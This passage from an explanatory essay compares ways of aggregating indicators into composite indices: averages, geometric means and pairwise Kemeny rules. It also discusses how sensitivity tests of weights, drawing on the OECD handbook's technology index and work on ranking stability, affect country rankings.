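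Munda and Nardo themselves accept the objection that the rule ignores how far apart the countries' scores are. If B's first score were 0 instead of 40, B would still beat A. The handbook mentions the possible fix of counting a lead in full only if it exceeds some threshold, but the designers would have to choose the threshold arbitrarily.

In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) built a test case with ten invented countries and five indicators. Country C has the worst carbon emissions and material footprint, but does fairly well on life expectancy, education and income. The plain average ranks it eighth, and most methods that use the size of the scores rank it ninth or tenth. The Kemeny rule ranks it sixth, because C beats four countries by three indicators to two. People often call pairwise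 rules "non-compensatory", since a large lead on one indicator cannot make up for losing on most of the others. But several narrow leads can make up for very poor scores on the other indicators, and here they put country C higher than the average did.

Designers who want to keep high scores from hiding a country's serious weakness can do so more directly by setting a minimum that every country must meet, or by using the geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. In the handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and another scores 6 on all four indicators. Both average 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14. The geometric mean puts Korea sixteenth on the technology index. Like the average, it puts country A ahead of country B, by 63 to 48. Limiting compensation is therefore not enough to make B win, which requires a rule that ignores the size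 of A's lead.

The usual reasons for ignoring strength of feeling in an election are also weaker when indicators replace voters. A patent count is already a measurement, and designers can see that 779 is far more than 289. They still have to decide how many patents are worth a year of schooling, and Munda and Nardo's method requires that judgment. Designers who can't justify any such rate have a good reason to use only the order of the scores.

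### Testing whether the weights matter

The OECD handbook tested the technology index by recalculating it many times, each time choosing at random how to rescale the data, which indicator to leave out (if any), how to set the weights, which of 20 experts to ask about them, and whether to use the average, the geometric mean or the pairwise rule. On average, countries ended up almost three places from their original rank. The countries at the top and bottom moved little, and Korea's rank varied most.

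The choice of rule alone explained about 25% of the variation in this average shift. Leaving out an indicator explained 15%, the choice of expert 7% and the method of setting weights 4%. About half the variation came from combinations of choices. When the handbook repeated the test using only averages, the ranking was much steadier and the weights mattered most. The method of setting them explained 21% of the variation and the choice of expert 20%. The second test covered 72 countries instead of 23, so the two sets of percentages are not strictly comparable.

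The choice of weights can still change an individual country's rank considerably. Norway ranks twelfth when all indicators have equal weight, fifth when each country is given, within limits, the weights that favor it most, and sixteenth when experts set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs. The expert weights give exports and university enrolment a combined 46% of the total, which lifts Korea from fifth to second.

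Many index makers test their weights less thoroughly. The *2025 Southeast Asia Eleven Nations Influence Index Report* (2025) describes a common procedure of raising or lowering one weight by 20%, adjusting the others to keep the total the same, and checking whether the ranking changes. Under these changes, Indonesia, Singapore and Malaysia stayed in the top three.

Countries A and B would pass this test under both rules. Changing the first weight by 20% takes it to 0.32 or 0.48, both between 1/11 and 1/2, so the average still favors A and the pairwise rule still favors B. If the first weight started at 0.45 instead, a 20% increase would take it to 0.54, which would reverse the pairwise result but not the average result.

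A more thorough test considers all possible weights. If every set of three weights that add up to 1 is equally likely, A wins on the average with about 83% of the sets, and B wins the pairwise comparison with 75%. Both verdicts look robust, although they contradict each other. Such a test can show that the verdict under a given rule doesn't depend much on the weights, but it can't show that the rule is the right one.

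Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, refined this kind of test for weighted averages. Earlier researchers measured a ranking's stability as the share of possible weights that reproduce it exactly. With many countries, this share can be tiny even if the only changes are swaps near the bottom. Chen and Jagadish also give partial credit for similar rankings, with a credit of e^(−d) for a ranking at distance d from the published one. The user chooses how to measure distance and can, for example, make changes at the top count for more.

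In their example, two rankings each result from 20% of the weights. Another 60% of the weights produce rankings at distance 1 from the first and distance 4 from the second. The first ranking has a stability of 0.42 and the second has 0.21. They stress that a stable ranking is not necessarily a good one.

Their hiring example also shows how much the result of a weight test depends on the rule. Candidate A scores 97 for aptitude and 95 for experience, and candidate B scores 99 and 89. Under the average, A stays ahead until aptitude has more than 75% of the weight. Under the pairwise rule, B's two-point lead in aptitude is enough to win once aptitude has more than 50%.

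Equal weights make the pairwise rule especially sensitive when the number of indicators is even, because countries often tie. With eight indicators, the United States ties four to four with both Finland and Sweden. When the handbook applies the Kemeny rule to these three countries plus Japan and Korea, three orders come out equally good, with the United States first, second and third respectively. If patents get slightly more weight than the other indicators, the only winning order has the United States first, Sweden second and Finland third. If telephones get slightly more, Sweden is first, Finland second and the United States third. When countries are ranked by weighted average instead, Finland comes first under all five sets of weights in the handbook.
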